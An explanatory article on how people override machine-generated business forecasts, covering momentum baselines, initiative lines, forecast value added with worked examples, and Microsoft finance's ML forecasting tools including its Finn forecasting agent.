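# Human overrides on automated business forecasts

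## How a baseline and planned initiatives become two forecasts

A business forecast estimates a figure that a company does not have yet, such as next month's sales of one product, next quarter's revenue or a bank's future loan losses. Many companies now let software make the first estimate. A statistical or machine-learning model finds the trends and seasonal patterns in past figures and projects them forward. Its output, before anyone changes it, is the baseline forecast.

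People then adjust the model's baseline forecast for things its data doesn't reflect, such as the sales director's decision to raise prices in April or an upcoming plant closure. Any change a person makes to the model's number is an override. (Banks call overrides of their credit-loss models overlays.) Some overrides represent an initiative, which is an action the company plans to take, such as a price rise or a product launch. Forecasters can add an initiative's expected effect to the baseline as a separate line. The final forecast is the baseline plus all initiatives and other overrides.

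The company then has two forecasts for the same period. The gap between them is meant to be the effect of what people plan to do and what they know, but it may also include wishful thinking, office politics, or effects the model had already counted. Much of the work of checking overrides is separating these.

### Who forecasts, and what for

In a large company, three groups usually do the forecasting. The financial planning and analysis (FP&A) team, which works for the chief financial officer (CFO), forecasts revenue, costs, profit and cash for the whole company. The business units, which each run a product line or a region, forecast their own sales and profit, and finance adds these up into a bottom-up forecast. Demand planners, who work more closely with the factories and warehouses, forecast how many units of each product customers will want, often by the week and for thousands of products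 at a time.

The use of a forecast depends on how far ahead it looks. Companies use short-term forecasts to schedule staff, production and transport, according to *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts. They use medium-term forecasts to decide what raw materials and machinery to buy and how many people to hire, and long-term forecasts to help plan strategy. The consequences of an error depend on what the forecast is used for. A demand forecast that is too high leaves unsold stock in a warehouse, and one that is too low leaves customers without goods. A revenue forecast that is too high can lead a company to hire more people than its sales can pay for.

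These groups do not always work from the same number. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes a process called sales and operations planning, in which sales, marketing, manufacturing and finance agree on one integrated set of plans. It contrasts this with a survey in which departments prepared separate forecasts in "islands of analysis". Each department has some private information, meaning knowledge about the future that is not in the model's data, and this is the basic argument for letting people override a model. A salesperson, for example, may know that a large customer is about to leave.

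### Forecasts, targets and budgets

A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen, while a target is what somebody would like to happen. OTexts adds a third term, planning, which means choosing actions that would bring the forecast up to the target. A budget is part of planning because it sets what each unit may spend over the year and what the company wants in return.

Suppose the target for the year is 110 million and the forecast has slipped to 102 million. Managers can use the 8 million gap to judge how much more they would have to do, or how large a shortfall to prepare for. If someone raises the forecast to 110 million just to match the target, the shortfall is still likely but no longer visible, and the factory makes goods that nobody really expects to sell.

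Deliberately biasing forecasts is common enough that the practices have names. Petropoulos and colleagues list "enforcing", where managers demand an inflated forecast to match a sales or financial goal, and "sandbagging", where staff forecast low to collect a reward for beating the number. Another is "spinning", or shaping a forecast so that colleagues will react well to it. They argue more broadly that everyone who handles a forecast has their own interests, which may not include accuracy.

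*Bringing a real-world edge to forecasting* (Agrawal, Khavkin and Slonim, 2020), an article published by the consulting firm McKinsey, describes a large industrial company that holds its unit managers to earnings targets and combines those targets into its forecast. The managers have become skilled at finding the one or two things that will meet their targets, often at the expense of quality and customer retention. Over several years, the best units keep committing to higher figures until their quality slips, the worst units get attention and recover, and the two change places. The article adds that some companies simply use the business plan as their forecast.

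### The momentum forecast

As a remedy, Agrawal and colleagues propose starting with a momentum forecast, a baseline that shows where the business is heading if it takes no new action. (McKinsey's term is "momentum case".) They advise a company to build it separately from the business plan, using internal data, external data and trends in the markets where it sells. Senior managers can then add new market information. Only after that do they assess each initiative, investment or strategic move against the momentum forecast.

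Setting the baseline before adding the initiatives is central to the advice. If a business unit gives finance a single figure of 103.5 million, nobody outside the unit can tell how much of it is trend, how much is the planned price rise and how much is ambition. Finance can only accept the figure or haggle over it. If the unit gives finance a baseline of 100 million and a list of planned initiatives, finance can argue about each item.

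Few companies seem to have had the necessary inputs ready. In the survey behind the article, of 130 North American CFOs in 2019, 94% used internal financial data in their forecasts, but only 35% used external market data. At 44% of the companies, the forecast included initiatives already under way. About 40% of the CFOs said their forecasts were not particularly accurate and the process was far too slow.

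McKinsey's later *Advanced FP&A practices for a volatile macroeconomic and business environment* calls for a "do-nothing" forecast. It says very few businesses have one, because what they call their base case usually includes planned initiatives. It tells businesses to remove those initiatives and then show them in layers on top of the do-nothing forecast.

Why do they creep in? McKinsey's *Are your strategy discussions stuck in an echo chamber?* blames ordinary career incentives: nobody wins promotion with a plan that predicts stagnation and falling margins. The typical result is the "hockey stick", a projection that dips briefly to allow for up-front investment and then climbs. For this reason the article would give the job of building the momentum forecast to the CFO or the chief strategy officer, who have less of a stake in any one unit. They would

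1. review about five years of the company's results against the results of its markets,
2. map every product to the market in which it ends up, and find out how fast that market is growing and what prices are doing,
3. work out what happens to profit margins as the mix of products shifts, and
4. calculate what the company would be worth if all this came true.

The fourth step tends to be uncomfortable because, according to McKinsey, business plans often imply a value per share 20 to 50 percent above the market price, while a momentum forecast may imply a value close to or below it.

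Two company examples in Agrawal and colleagues show the method at work. The first is a maker of construction products. Its business lines each proposed initiatives without any view of the others, so that the people in charge of grouts and concrete knew nothing of what the frame-reinforcement business had in mind, and senior leaders could not compare the proposals. The FP&A team built a momentum forecast line by line from the conditions in each market, where the company had previously applied one rate of improvement to everything. According to the article, leaders could then move resources and take on initiatives with much more agility. (The article also calls the new line-by-line figures "targets", so even here the distinction between a forecast and a target did not hold for long.)

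The second example, a fashion company, started with the business units' own forecasts. The central FP&A team ran a simple regression to see which units were forecasting a statistically significant change in their performance or growth. Only those units had to supply a detailed list of initiatives showing how they planned to achieve the change.

The fashion company's method takes little effort, and it requires whoever departs from the trend to justify the departure. But a unit that forecasts more of the same passes the test even when its market has just collapsed, and so does a unit that deliberately forecasts a little low every year. A momentum forecast built on outside market data might catch the collapse.

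The article does not name the company in either example or report forecast errors before and after the change, and it comes from a firm that sells this kind of advice. The main support for the momentum forecast is therefore the argument that people can check a sum more easily when they can see its terms. That seems right, but easier checking does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate.

### What an initiative line records

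An outsider can challenge the number on an initiative line if the line gives the cause, owner, start date, size and probability, and the evidence for each. For a price rise, the line might look like this (the details are invented).

| Entry | Price rise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | List prices go up 4% on one product range | The approved price list |
| Owner | Head of sales for that range | Written acceptance by that person |
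| Start date | 1 April | Date in the notices to customers |
| Size | +3.0 million this year | What sales did after earlier price rises |
| Probability | 100% | Decision minutes, and how often past price rises went ahead on time |

The start date is often the entry that makes the forecast wrong, even though it looks like a formality. If a launch slips from July to October, the product is on sale for three months of that calendar year instead of six, which probably halves the launch's effect on the year's sales, even if everyone was right about the product.

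Size and probability need separate entries because people otherwise combine them in ways that nobody can undo. One manager enters the full effect of a launch that may never happen, and another halves it without saying so. McKinsey describes the same fault in whole plans, where one unit submits a plan with a 10 percent chance of coming true, another submits one with a 90 percent chance, and finance adds the two together without being told the odds. At one conference, about 15 percent of the senior executives present had never seen a probability in a cash flow forecast. Once the probability is explicit, finance can multiply it by the size to get the expected value. A project with a 90 percent chance of yielding 100 million has an expected value of 90 million, and one with a 50 percent chance of yielding 150 million has an expected value of 75 million.

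McKinsey also recommends that the line show what would happen if the initiative does better or worse than planned. In its example, a new product reaches the market within 12 months, takes a 15 percent share within two years and raises operating profit by seven percentage points. The plan then shows how many more points the company would gain by beating those targets. The whole model should also have a single owner, ideally the head of FP&A, who vets the probabilities that others enter.

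Some experiments support asking for evidence. In the studies that Petropoulos and colleagues review, people made fewer gratuitous overrides when they had to write down their reasons. They made better overrides when they could consult a database of outcomes from comparable past cases or break a judgment into easier parts. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where participants had no bonus tied to the forecast. The review also lists optimism bias among the causes of harmful overrides, and the record of upward overrides in supply chains supports this.

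### Measuring the error

To find out whether the second forecast improves on the first, a company has to measure the error of both. The most common measure in business is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the errors as a percentage of the actual values. For $n$ forecasts $F_i$ and actual values $A_i$,

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{A_i - F_i}{A_i}\right|$$

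The absolute value bars mean that errors of 5% too high and 5% too low both count as 5%, so they do not cancel. Weisstein notes in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that the formula is undefined when an actual figure is zero, becomes unstable when actual figures are close to zero, and causes problems when they can have different signs. These are usually not problems for revenue, but they are for profit, which can be slightly positive one quarter and negative the next.

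Forecast value added (FVA) is the difference that one step in the process makes to the error. Here the step is the override:

$$\text{FVA} = \text{error of the baseline} - \text{error after the override}$$

A positive figure means the override helped. The error can be a MAPE or an amount of money, as long as both terms use the same measure. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) gives an example that begins one step earlier, with a naive forecast that repeats the last actual value. The naive forecast has a MAPE of 50%, the model 40%, and the final forecast after management's overrides 42%. The model cut the error by ten percentage points, but the managers' overrides raised it by two. Someone who compared only the final forecast with the naive one would see an eight-point improvement and would probably be satisfied.

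At Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer-goods company, management's adjustments made the model's forecasts less accurate. In the table that Petropoulos and colleagues reproduce, accuracy (100% minus MAPE) was 60% for the naive forecast, 65% for the model's forecast and 62% after management adjusted it. Gilliland, writing earlier about the same analysis, reports that the adjustments reduced accuracy by two points rather than three.

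For each item and period, the calculation needs only the baseline, the final forecast and the actual value. A hundred products over 52 weeks make 5,200 records. But the company has to save the baseline before anyone overwrites it, and to judge individual initiatives it also has to save each initiative's line.

### A worked example

All figures are in millions. The model's baseline for next year's revenue is 100. The business units then submit three initiatives:

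- a price rise, worth +3.0,
- a product launch, worth 4.0 if it happens, with a probability of 50%, hence +2.0,
- the closure of some sites, worth −1.5.

The final forecast is therefore 100 + 3.0 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 103.5.

This forecast counts part of the effect of price rises twice. The company has raised its prices every year in the data, which partly explains its past revenue growth. The model projects that growth forward, so the baseline already includes 1.0 of the 3.0 added for price. Petropoulos and colleagues list such double counting among the likely causes of harmful overrides, and McKinsey lists it among the errors that follow when a company cannot show its momentum forecast plainly. Cutting the price line to 2.0 gives a final forecast of 102.5.

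At the end of the year actual revenue turns out to be 101.5.

| | With double counting | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Price rise | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Product launch | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Closures | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Final forecast** | **103.5** | **102.5** |
| Actual revenue | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error of the final forecast | 2.0 | 1.0 |
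| **Forecast value added** | **−0.5** | **+0.5** |

The same three initiatives, backed by the same sales staff, make the forecast worse when they are double counted and better when they are not. The error is about 1.5% of actual revenue for the baseline, 2.0% with double counting and 1.0% without. The business units did have useful information, but 1.0 of what they added was already in the model. Someone who saw only the −0.5 might wrongly conclude that they had nothing worth adding.

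To measure how much of the effect of price rises is already in the baseline, a company can remove the estimated effect of past rises from the historical data and run the model again. If the baseline falls from 100.0 to 99.0, the original included 1.0 from price rises. This requires a decent estimate of what past price rises did, which many companies will not have. A rougher check is to ask, for each initiative, whether the company has done something similar in most past years. If it has, some of the effect is probably already in the baseline, and the unit should claim only what goes beyond the usual.

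The example also shows that "momentum" is ambiguous. A model trained on a company's history produces a forecast closer to "do the usual" than "do nothing", because the history includes whatever the company usually did. A yearly price rise can therefore count as a new action or as part of going on as before, as long as everyone uses the same definition. Finance can leave the baseline at 100 and enter a price line of 2.0, or it can take the 1.0 out of the baseline, start from 99.0 and enter the full 3.0. Both methods give 102.5.

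But they lead to different scores. A starting point of 99.0 misses actual revenue by 2.5, so the value added by the corrected lines would rise from +0.5 to +1.5, even though no forecast has improved. This gives a unit that wants to look good a reason to argue for the lower starting point. Removing the 1.0 is also a human change to the model's number, so the baseline used for scoring should stay at the model's original 100.

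The launch will either happen or not, so the 2.0 on its line is an average of two outcomes, neither of which is 2.0. With the corrected price line, the forecast is 104.5 if the product comes out and 100.5 if it does not. If it never came out, revenue was 1.0 higher than the total of the remaining lines. If it did come out, revenue was 3.0 lower than forecast, and something went badly wrong with the launch, the price rise or the baseline. The error of the final forecast is 1.0 in both cases, so the error alone does not show which one occurred. This is a good reason to keep the lines after the year has ended and to note against each what actually took place.

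One year of one company's revenue proves very little. Gilliland warns that some differences in forecast value added will be too small to matter and others will be due to chance, and advises further analysis before changing the process. A pattern over many periods is stronger evidence. McKinsey mentions a consumer-goods company that compared its forecasts with results and found it had consistently overestimated monthly sales by about five percentage points, an error regular enough to correct easily once found.

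### The outcome that nobody observes

The table gives the baseline an error of 1.5, which is a fair description if the baseline was meant to forecast actual revenue. If it was a momentum forecast, it estimated revenue for a year in which the company took no new action. The company raised its prices and closed its sites, so we can't observe what revenue would have been otherwise or measure the baseline's error as a momentum forecast.

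Revenue of 101.5 could have come about in two ways. Revenue without the initiatives might have been 98.0, with the initiatives adding 3.5. In that case, the momentum forecast was 2.0 too high, and the business units delivered exactly the total they had promised in their first submission. Alternatively, revenue without the initiatives might have been 101.0, with the initiatives adding 0.5. In that case, the momentum forecast was 1.0 too low, and the units delivered a seventh of what they had promised. Nobody can tell from the revenue total which happened, because it is the same in both cases, but the unit heads will naturally prefer the first explanation.

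This weakens one of the benefits that McKinsey expects from layered forecasts, which is that managers can receive credit or blame for how their initiatives fare. Anyone can check whether the price rise started on 1 April and whether customers paid the new price. The size of its effect on revenue can't be checked in the same way, because the company never observes what its revenue would have been without the price rise.

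Leaving planned initiatives out of the baseline also changes how to read forecast value added. When initiatives go ahead and have any effect, a forecast that includes a rough guess at that effect should be more accurate than one that leaves it out, so a positive figure is fairly easy to achieve. A negative figure over many periods is more informative, because it means the guesses were worse than assuming no effect.

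A backtest doesn't solve this problem either. In a backtest, the model forecasts a past period from the data available before it, and the analyst compares the forecast with what happened. But the company was launching products and changing prices in those periods too, so the backtest measures how well the model forecasts the business with such initiatives included. The closest test of a momentum forecast would be a backtest on periods when the company started nothing new, if there were any. Staggering an initiative can also partly help, for example by raising prices in some regions three months before the others. The regions that wait then give a rough estimate of what would have happened without the price rise, provided that they resemble the rest.

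Managers ask for a momentum forecast so that they can act on it, and their actions can make it wrong. Petropoulos and colleagues call forecasts that defeat themselves in this way "self-negating". A healthcare-equipment company in the McKinsey article on echo chambers could easily end up with one. Its strategy team learned that Asian competitors would bring a rival technology to market within three to five years. The head of the product segment had assumed that cost cuts would make up for any fall in prices. The momentum forecast showed margins deteriorating significantly for the whole company, and the team used it to start a discussion about how much to invest in response, or whether to sell. If the company invests and margins hold, the forecast will look far too pessimistic in the records, even though it was useful in prompting the investment.

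### How many finance teams use AI to forecast

Estimates of how many finance teams use AI in forecasting depend heavily on what the survey counts as AI. FP&A Trends Group (2025), a network for finance professionals, asked specifically about machine learning in forecasting and found that its use had fallen from 11% in 2021 to 6% in 2024. The consulting firm Protiviti surveyed 902 finance leaders around the world in the second quarter of 2026 about AI of any kind, including generative AI and software agents, so its figures include teams that use a chatbot somewhere in the process but have no model to produce a baseline. In Protiviti's *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* (2026), 77% of finance organisations use AI, and 76% of those use it for financial forecasting, which is about 59% of all the finance teams surveyed, up from about 42% a year earlier.

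## Microsoft's finance department

Microsoft's finance department has been forecasting revenue with machine learning for about ten years. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Mike Tokic, who builds the department's forecasting tools. Tokic (2024), in *Microsoft Finance ML Forecasting Journey*, dates the start to the summer of 2015, although Microsoft's *AI in Finance* gives 2016. Amy Hood, the CFO, borrowed a few data scientists from the company's cloud division, and they built a model that forecast worldwide quarterly revenue for each major product.

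At first, the sales and product finance teams kept making their own forecasts and compared them with the model's. When the two differed, a team could change its forecast or find out why. Tokic puts the model's average error at about 1% to 2%, compared with 2% to 4% for the manual forecasts.

### The old country forecasts

The department's largest forecasting job was in the regional sales offices. Microsoft sells in more than 100 countries, and dozens of local finance teams forecast commercial revenue for their own territories every October, January and April. Each forecast covered the rest of the fiscal year, which runs from July to June. Each team had its own method, often an Excel model so large that people were afraid it would crash.

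The country figures then went into regional totals and finally a worldwide one, and senior finance leaders could change the number at each level. According to Tokic, the number that reached Hood was completely different from what the country teams had sent in, and the process could take a month or more.

Suppose a country team forecasts 100, a regional leader raises that to 104, the next leader up lowers it to 102, and a vice-president raises it to 105. If revenue comes in at 101, the country team's forecast was off by 1 and the final forecast by 4. Both increases made the forecast less accurate and the cut made it more accurate, but a company that keeps only the 105 cannot tell.

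Tokic describes the result as layers of bias, but acknowledges that some of the changes probably improved the forecast. Microsoft's *Financial forecasting*, a one-page summary of the project, lists "gaming" as another problem. Neither source measures how much any layer helped or hurt.

### Commercial Predict

In 2017 a central finance team built Commercial Predict, a single Excel model for every country team to use. It offered several forecasting methods. Here is how three of them might forecast one product's revenue in one country next quarter, in millions (the figures are invented).

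- The pipeline method takes the value of the deals that sales staff are working on and multiplies it by the share that closed in similar past quarters. With 40 in the pipeline and a share of 25%, the forecast is 10.0.
- The growth method takes the same quarter last year and adds the usual growth. With 9.0 last year and growth of 6%, the forecast is about 9.5.
- Exponential smoothing averages past figures and gives recent ones more weight. If the latest quarter was 10.0 after removing the seasonal pattern, the earlier average was 9.5 and the latest quarter has a weight of 0.4, the forecast is 0.4 × 10.0 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 9.7.

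The team ran this prototype alongside the old process. Tokic reports that the prototype was at least as accurate and took half the time. The country teams had never agreed on how detailed the forecasts should be, and the question stayed open until senior leaders decided it. Engineers then built a proper version within six months, and it launched in 2018.

A forecast cycle in the new tool went like this:

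1. Data engineers collected past revenue and pipeline data, ran all the methods in advance and stored the results in a shared database.
2. An analyst opened an Excel file and selected a country, its products and its customer segments. The forecasts from all the methods then appeared in the file.
3. The analyst compared them with what they expected to happen in the business, and picked one or combined several.
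4. The analyst made overrides for things the methods could not reflect, such as an upcoming tax change or a change in product strategy.
5. The analyst saved the final forecast to the database, where finance leaders could watch the total take shape, and exported a file for the company's planning system.

In the example, the analyst might average the pipeline and smoothing forecasts to get 9.85. If customers had bought early to avoid a tax rise, the analyst might subtract 0.25, leaving a final forecast of 9.6.

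The analyst used judgment both in choosing the methods and in making the 0.25 tax adjustment, but only the adjustment looks like an override. The growth method would have given 9.5 and the pipeline method 10.0, a difference twice as large as the adjustment. An analyst who wanted a higher number could therefore get one without an override. To measure the forecast value added by people, the tool would need to save a default forecast before the analyst sees the options.

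The project ended the use of separate spreadsheets, which Microsoft's summary describes as stopping manual forecasts for each country. The country teams still chose the methods and made overrides, but they now did so in one place, from the same starting numbers.

### Fusion and Finn

Commercial Predict moved from Excel to a web page and then back to Excel. In 2022 it became Fusion, an Excel add-in that works in much the same way but also handles other finance forecasts.

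That still left hundreds of smaller forecasts, too many for the department's data scientists to handle one at a time. In 2019 Tokic built Finn, a tool that lets analysts upload their own data and get a forecast back. Finn cleans the data, trains a range of models, backtests them and selects the most accurate model or average of models. A colleague's first reaction to the demonstration was that nobody in finance would follow the steps. The first version required users to fill in an Excel template, and a web version followed in 2021. Microsoft also released the code as a free package called finnts, and Fusion now uses Finn for its machine-learning forecasts.

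### Time saved and accuracy

According to Tokic, Commercial Predict cut the time needed to produce the quarterly forecast from 21 business days to 10. Microsoft's summary also reports a 50% cut in time, and savings of $2.4 million a year.

The $2.4 million saving looks like an estimate built on other estimates. Tokic assumes that 40% of the department's 5,000 employees forecast for 12 days a year, at $1,000 a day. This puts the annual cost of forecasting at $24 million, and Tokic credits the commercial forecast with saving 10% of it. The fall in working days is more direct evidence.

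The accuracy figures are harder to use because they all come from Microsoft or its employees, who don't give the number of forecasts behind them. Besides the early worldwide comparison, Microsoft has stated that machine learning halved the variance of its revenue forecasts from the actual results, which fits Tokic's numbers. In a podcast by Datarails, a finance-software company, the Microsoft data scientist Daniel Sousa-Lennox said that Finn had helped one team reach 99% accuracy on revenue from a cloud product.

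A worldwide error of 1% to 2% is also a poor measure of accuracy in individual countries, because their errors can cancel out. If two countries each have revenue of 100 and the forecasts are 105 and 95, the average country error is 5%, but the error in the total is zero.

The published figures compare the new process with the old one, not the model's baseline with the final forecast after the analysts had changed it. They therefore don't show whether the analysts' changes helped. The new process could have beaten the old one even if those changes made a good baseline slightly worse.

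### Why most projects stop at a comparison

Tokic (2024), in *FAQ on Machine Learning Forecasting*, divides the adoption of a machine-learning forecast into three phases.

| Phase | What the team does with the model's forecast |
|---|---|
| Initial development | Builds a prototype and looks at its accuracy |
| Triangulation point | Compares it with the manual forecast, which the company still uses |
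| Baseline forecast | Drops the manual forecast, starts from the model's number and builds on it |

Tokic estimates that 80% of projects never get beyond the comparison. Tokic adapted the number from a common saying about machine-learning projects, so it is better read as "most" than as a count.

A team can easily compare Finn with its manual forecast, since producing a Finn forecast takes less than a day. But the team then has to make two forecasts with no extra time. Without a deadline for dropping the manual forecast, teams can keep falling back on it every quarter. Some teams have used Finn for years only as a comparison. Others started out enthusiastic and lost interest within two months.

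Forecast owners also tend to hold the model to a higher standard than themselves, asking for an error below 1% even if their own forecasts miss by 10%. Tokic advises teams to agree on a benchmark beforehand, such as switching to the model if its error is 9% or less when the manual error is 10%. Tokic also recommends a deadline, such as two quarters from now, and an order from a senior leader.

The agreed benchmark seems the most useful of these, because it stops people from changing the target after they see the results. But the short deadline makes the benchmark harder to rely on. Two quarters give only two comparisons for each quarterly forecast, so a difference of one percentage point could easily be luck. Once the team drops its manual forecast, it can no longer make new comparisons. A company that operates in dozens of countries can learn faster by pooling their results, provided that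 one event, such as a recession, does not affect them all at once.

Using the model's forecast as the baseline, rather than as a comparison for the official manual forecast, also changes what people have to justify. Every departure from the model's number becomes a visible override, whereas before, an analyst could ignore the model without recording a reason.

### What analysts lose with the spreadsheet

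In a spreadsheet, an analyst can click on the forecast of 10.0, follow the formula back to a pipeline of 40 and a closing share of 25%, and then trace the 25% to whoever entered it. Some statistical models are almost as easy to follow. If a linear regression sets revenue at 2.0 plus 0.8 times last year's revenue, and last year's was 10.0, anyone can see why the forecast is 10.0.

The more accurate models are often harder to understand. Some combine many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and Finn may average several models of different kinds. These models have no formula short enough for an analyst to follow. Tokic thinks people have to give up tracing such a model and instead test it by changing the inputs and looking at the outputs.

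Finance teams lose something when they can't trace a forecast through a spreadsheet, but perhaps less than they think. Tracing shows how someone arrived at a number and can expose a broken formula or an outdated tax rate, but it can't show whether 25% is a good estimate of the share of deals that will close. The analyst has to check that against past results, which is also the first thing to do with a model.

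### Backtests

Tokic suggests four backtests, one for each of the last four quarters, for a monthly forecast that extends three months ahead and has at least five years of data. The invented figures below show what the results might look like, with the months added up into quarters.

| Quarter | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 104.5 | 110.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 126.0 | 120.0 | 5% |
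| 4 | 120.0 | 125.0 | 4% |

The MAPE is (2 + 5 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 4%. Tokic's rule of thumb for monthly, quarterly and yearly forecasts is that a MAPE under 5% is good, under 3% is great and under 1% is amazing. He adds that the error of the previous process matters more. If the old spreadsheet had a MAPE of 6% over the same four quarters, the model cut the error by a third. The forecast in the table was too low in three of the four quarters, which an analyst might want to look into before adding an override.

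Spreadsheet forecasts that rely heavily on human judgment are hard to test this way, because nobody can forecast last spring without hindsight. The company can only score the forecasts it saved at the time.

However, backtests tend to slightly overstate the chosen model's accuracy. Finn sets aside separate periods for adjusting each model's settings, but Microsoft's *back testing and hyperparameter tuning* explains that it uses the backtest periods to select the best model, so the winner's reported error comes from the same quarters used to choose it. Hood (2024), in a handout for a summit of chief executives, puts the number of models at more than 25. With that many candidates, the winner's low error is probably partly luck. The fairest test is to save its next few forecasts and compare them with the actual results.

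A backtest also can't show how the model will handle something new. Tokic gives the example of a company about to change a price for the first time. No model can have learned the effect from the company's data, so an override for it would not be double counting.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. In Tokic's example, next month's forecast is $100 and the 80% interval runs from $80 to $120, so the actual value should fall in that range four times out of five.

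Finn calculates its 80% and 95% intervals from the errors in its backtests, according to Microsoft. One common way of doing this assumes that the errors follow a bell curve around zero. If $F$ is the forecast and $s$ is the standard deviation of past errors, meaning their typical spread, then

$$\text{80\% interval} = F \pm 1.28\,s \qquad \text{95\% interval} = F \pm 1.96\,s$$

With a forecast of 100 and a spread of 15.6, the 80% interval is 80 to 120 and the 95% interval is about 69 to 131.

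Analysts can check the model's 80% intervals against past results. Over 20 months, about 16 actual values should fall inside them. If only 11 did, the intervals are too narrow and people are probably relying on the model too much.

The interval also shows how large an override is relative to the forecast's uncertainty. Suppose the interval is 80 to 120, an analyst raises the forecast from 100 to 105, and sales come in at 112. The override helped, but sales of 112 would have been unremarkable even if the analyst had known nothing. It would take many such overrides to tell whether the analyst has useful private information.

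Finance teams used to scenarios may misread the two ends of the range as a good case and a bad case, which Tokic warns against. A bad case in a spreadsheet describes a specific event, such as the loss of a large customer, and usually has no probability attached, whereas the lower end of an interval has a probability but doesn't describe a specific event. The interval also depends on the future being like the past, and *Time Series First Principles* (2024) gives a new product launch as an example of what it can't easily allow for. If a launch is coming, the analyst needs a separate initiative line with its own range.

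### Which inputs matter overall

Analysts can also ask which inputs a model depends on most. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* describes a result in which last month's sales are the strongest predictor of next month's, while the number of customers and promotions are noticeably weaker predictors.

One way to find this out is to shuffle one input's past values, so that they no longer match the right months, and see how much worse the forecasts get. Suppose the model's MAPE is normally 4%.

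| Input shuffled | MAPE afterwards |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the same month last year | 12% |
| Sales pipeline | 6% |
| Interest rate | 4.1% |

This model relies heavily on last year's revenue and hardly at all on interest rates. If the CFO has been explaining the forecast in terms of interest rates, that explanation is wrong. The same test can expose a serious mistake in the data. A suspiciously important input may contain information that nobody has when the real forecast is due, such as invoices that staff enter after the month ends.

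The ranking can mislead when two inputs carry nearly the same information. The value of the pipeline and the number of open deals usually rise and fall together, so shuffling one may barely reduce accuracy while the model can still use the other. Both then look unimportant, although the forecast would be less accurate without them.

The ranking also doesn't show whether an initiative is already in the baseline. A model without price inputs can still pick up the effect of yearly price rises from past revenue. A spreadsheet has the same problem when someone types in "usual growth of 6%", but the analyst can see the 6% and ask what it includes.

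### Which inputs drove one number

Many tools use Shapley values to explain a single forecast, such as why next March's is 100, which an overall ranking doesn't do. Shapley values divide up the gap between the model's average prediction and a particular prediction. *Appendix 4*, from the manual of the finance-software vendor OneStream, describes them as showing how the model gets from the average to that prediction.

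Take a model with two inputs and an average prediction of 90 (again, the figures are invented).

| Inputs the model uses | Prediction for March |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90 |
| Pipeline only | 96 |
| Last year's revenue only | 98 |
| Both | 100 |

The pipeline's effect on the prediction depends on the order in which the inputs are added. The pipeline raises the prediction by 6, from 90 to 96, if it is added first, but by only 2, from 98 to 100, if it is added after last year's revenue. Its Shapley value is the average, 4. Last year's revenue adds 8 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6. The explanation is then 90 + 4 + 6 = 100. With more inputs, the software averages over all possible orders, or estimates that average.

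This is the most useful check for someone about to make an override. Suppose the analyst wants to add 3 for a large deal that sales staff expect to close in March. The breakdown shows that the pipeline has already raised the forecast by 4, which may include the deal. The analyst can check whether the deal is in the pipeline data and, if it is, remove it and run the model again. If the forecast falls from 100 to 98, it already included 2 for the deal, so only 1 of the planned 3 is new.

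The breakdown describes the model, though, not the customers. A value of 4 for the pipeline doesn't mean that a better pipeline would cause more sales, or that the pipeline data is correct. In the old spreadsheet, an analyst who disagreed with the 25% closing share could change it to 20%. The analyst can't edit a Shapley value in the same way, but can correct the data, choose a different model or add an override.

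### Who answers for a wrong number

Tokic (2023), in *Three Levels of Machine Learning Adoption in Finance*, lists three questions a finance team will ask about a model: whether it is at least as accurate as the current process, whether anyone can explain its forecast, and whether anyone can explain the difference if it forecast $100 and the actual figure was $110. Tokic considers the last question the hardest and thinks few data scientists work on it, because explaining such differences is routine in finance but rare elsewhere.

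A team can partly explain a forecast's error by rerunning the model with the actual values of its inputs. Suppose the model used a predicted exchange rate to forecast 100, and the result was 110. If the model would have produced 104 with the actual rate, the wrong exchange rate caused 4 of the 10 units of error, and something the model missed caused the other 6. If an analyst had raised the forecast to 105, the override removed half of the error. To make this comparison, the team has to save the model's inputs as well as the baseline and the override.

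The CFO will still want to know who is responsible. Tokic accepts that blaming the machine is no answer, but also that people find it hard to answer for work they did not do, especially if another team built the model. Tokic offers three remedies:

- Senior leaders should commit to the model openly and accept that nobody can audit it like a spreadsheet.
- Analysts should be able to make small overrides. The model does about 80% of the work, and people finish the other 20%.
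- Analysts should produce the model's forecast themselves with a tool such as Finn, because people value what they have helped to make.

The second remedy may not make forecasts more accurate. An analyst who knows about a tax change has a reason to override the model, but one who changes 100 to 101 just to feel that the forecast is theirs does not, and the change is as likely to hurt as to help. Letting people adjust a model may well make them more willing to use it, which experimenters have tested directly, but that benefit is separate from accuracy.

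Dividing the responsibility would be clearer. The analyst would answer for the override, the team that runs the model for the baseline, and the leader who ordered the switch for the decision to rely on it. An analyst who leaves the baseline alone would still have some responsibility, since failing to mention that a big customer is leaving is also a mistake. This arrangement needs good records. Hood's handout recommends leaving a "data trail" to address worries about black boxes, and having people validate results before fully automating a process. In July 2024, however, Tokic still listed an easy way to make and track overrides among the things to add to Finn.

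The checking Tokic describes is also informal. The people who build the tools and the people who use them do this checking together, whereas at banks, staff who did not build a model validate it before the bank relies on it.

### The Finn agent

The plan had been to teach analysts to use machine learning, but in mid-2025 it changed to having software use it for them. Tokic (2025), in *First Thoughts on Forecasting AI Agents*, imagined an AI agent (a language model that can run other programs to complete a task) that would prepare forecasts, answer "what if" questions and explain why results differed from the forecast. It would also apply overrides. For example, if an analyst asked for another 10 million of revenue, the agent would spread it across countries according to their seasonal patterns.

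Microsoft finance launched a first version that October. *Finn Forecasting AI Agent Launch* (Tokic, 2025) describes three skills: finding a good forecast, updating it and explaining it. These skills did not include spreading overrides.

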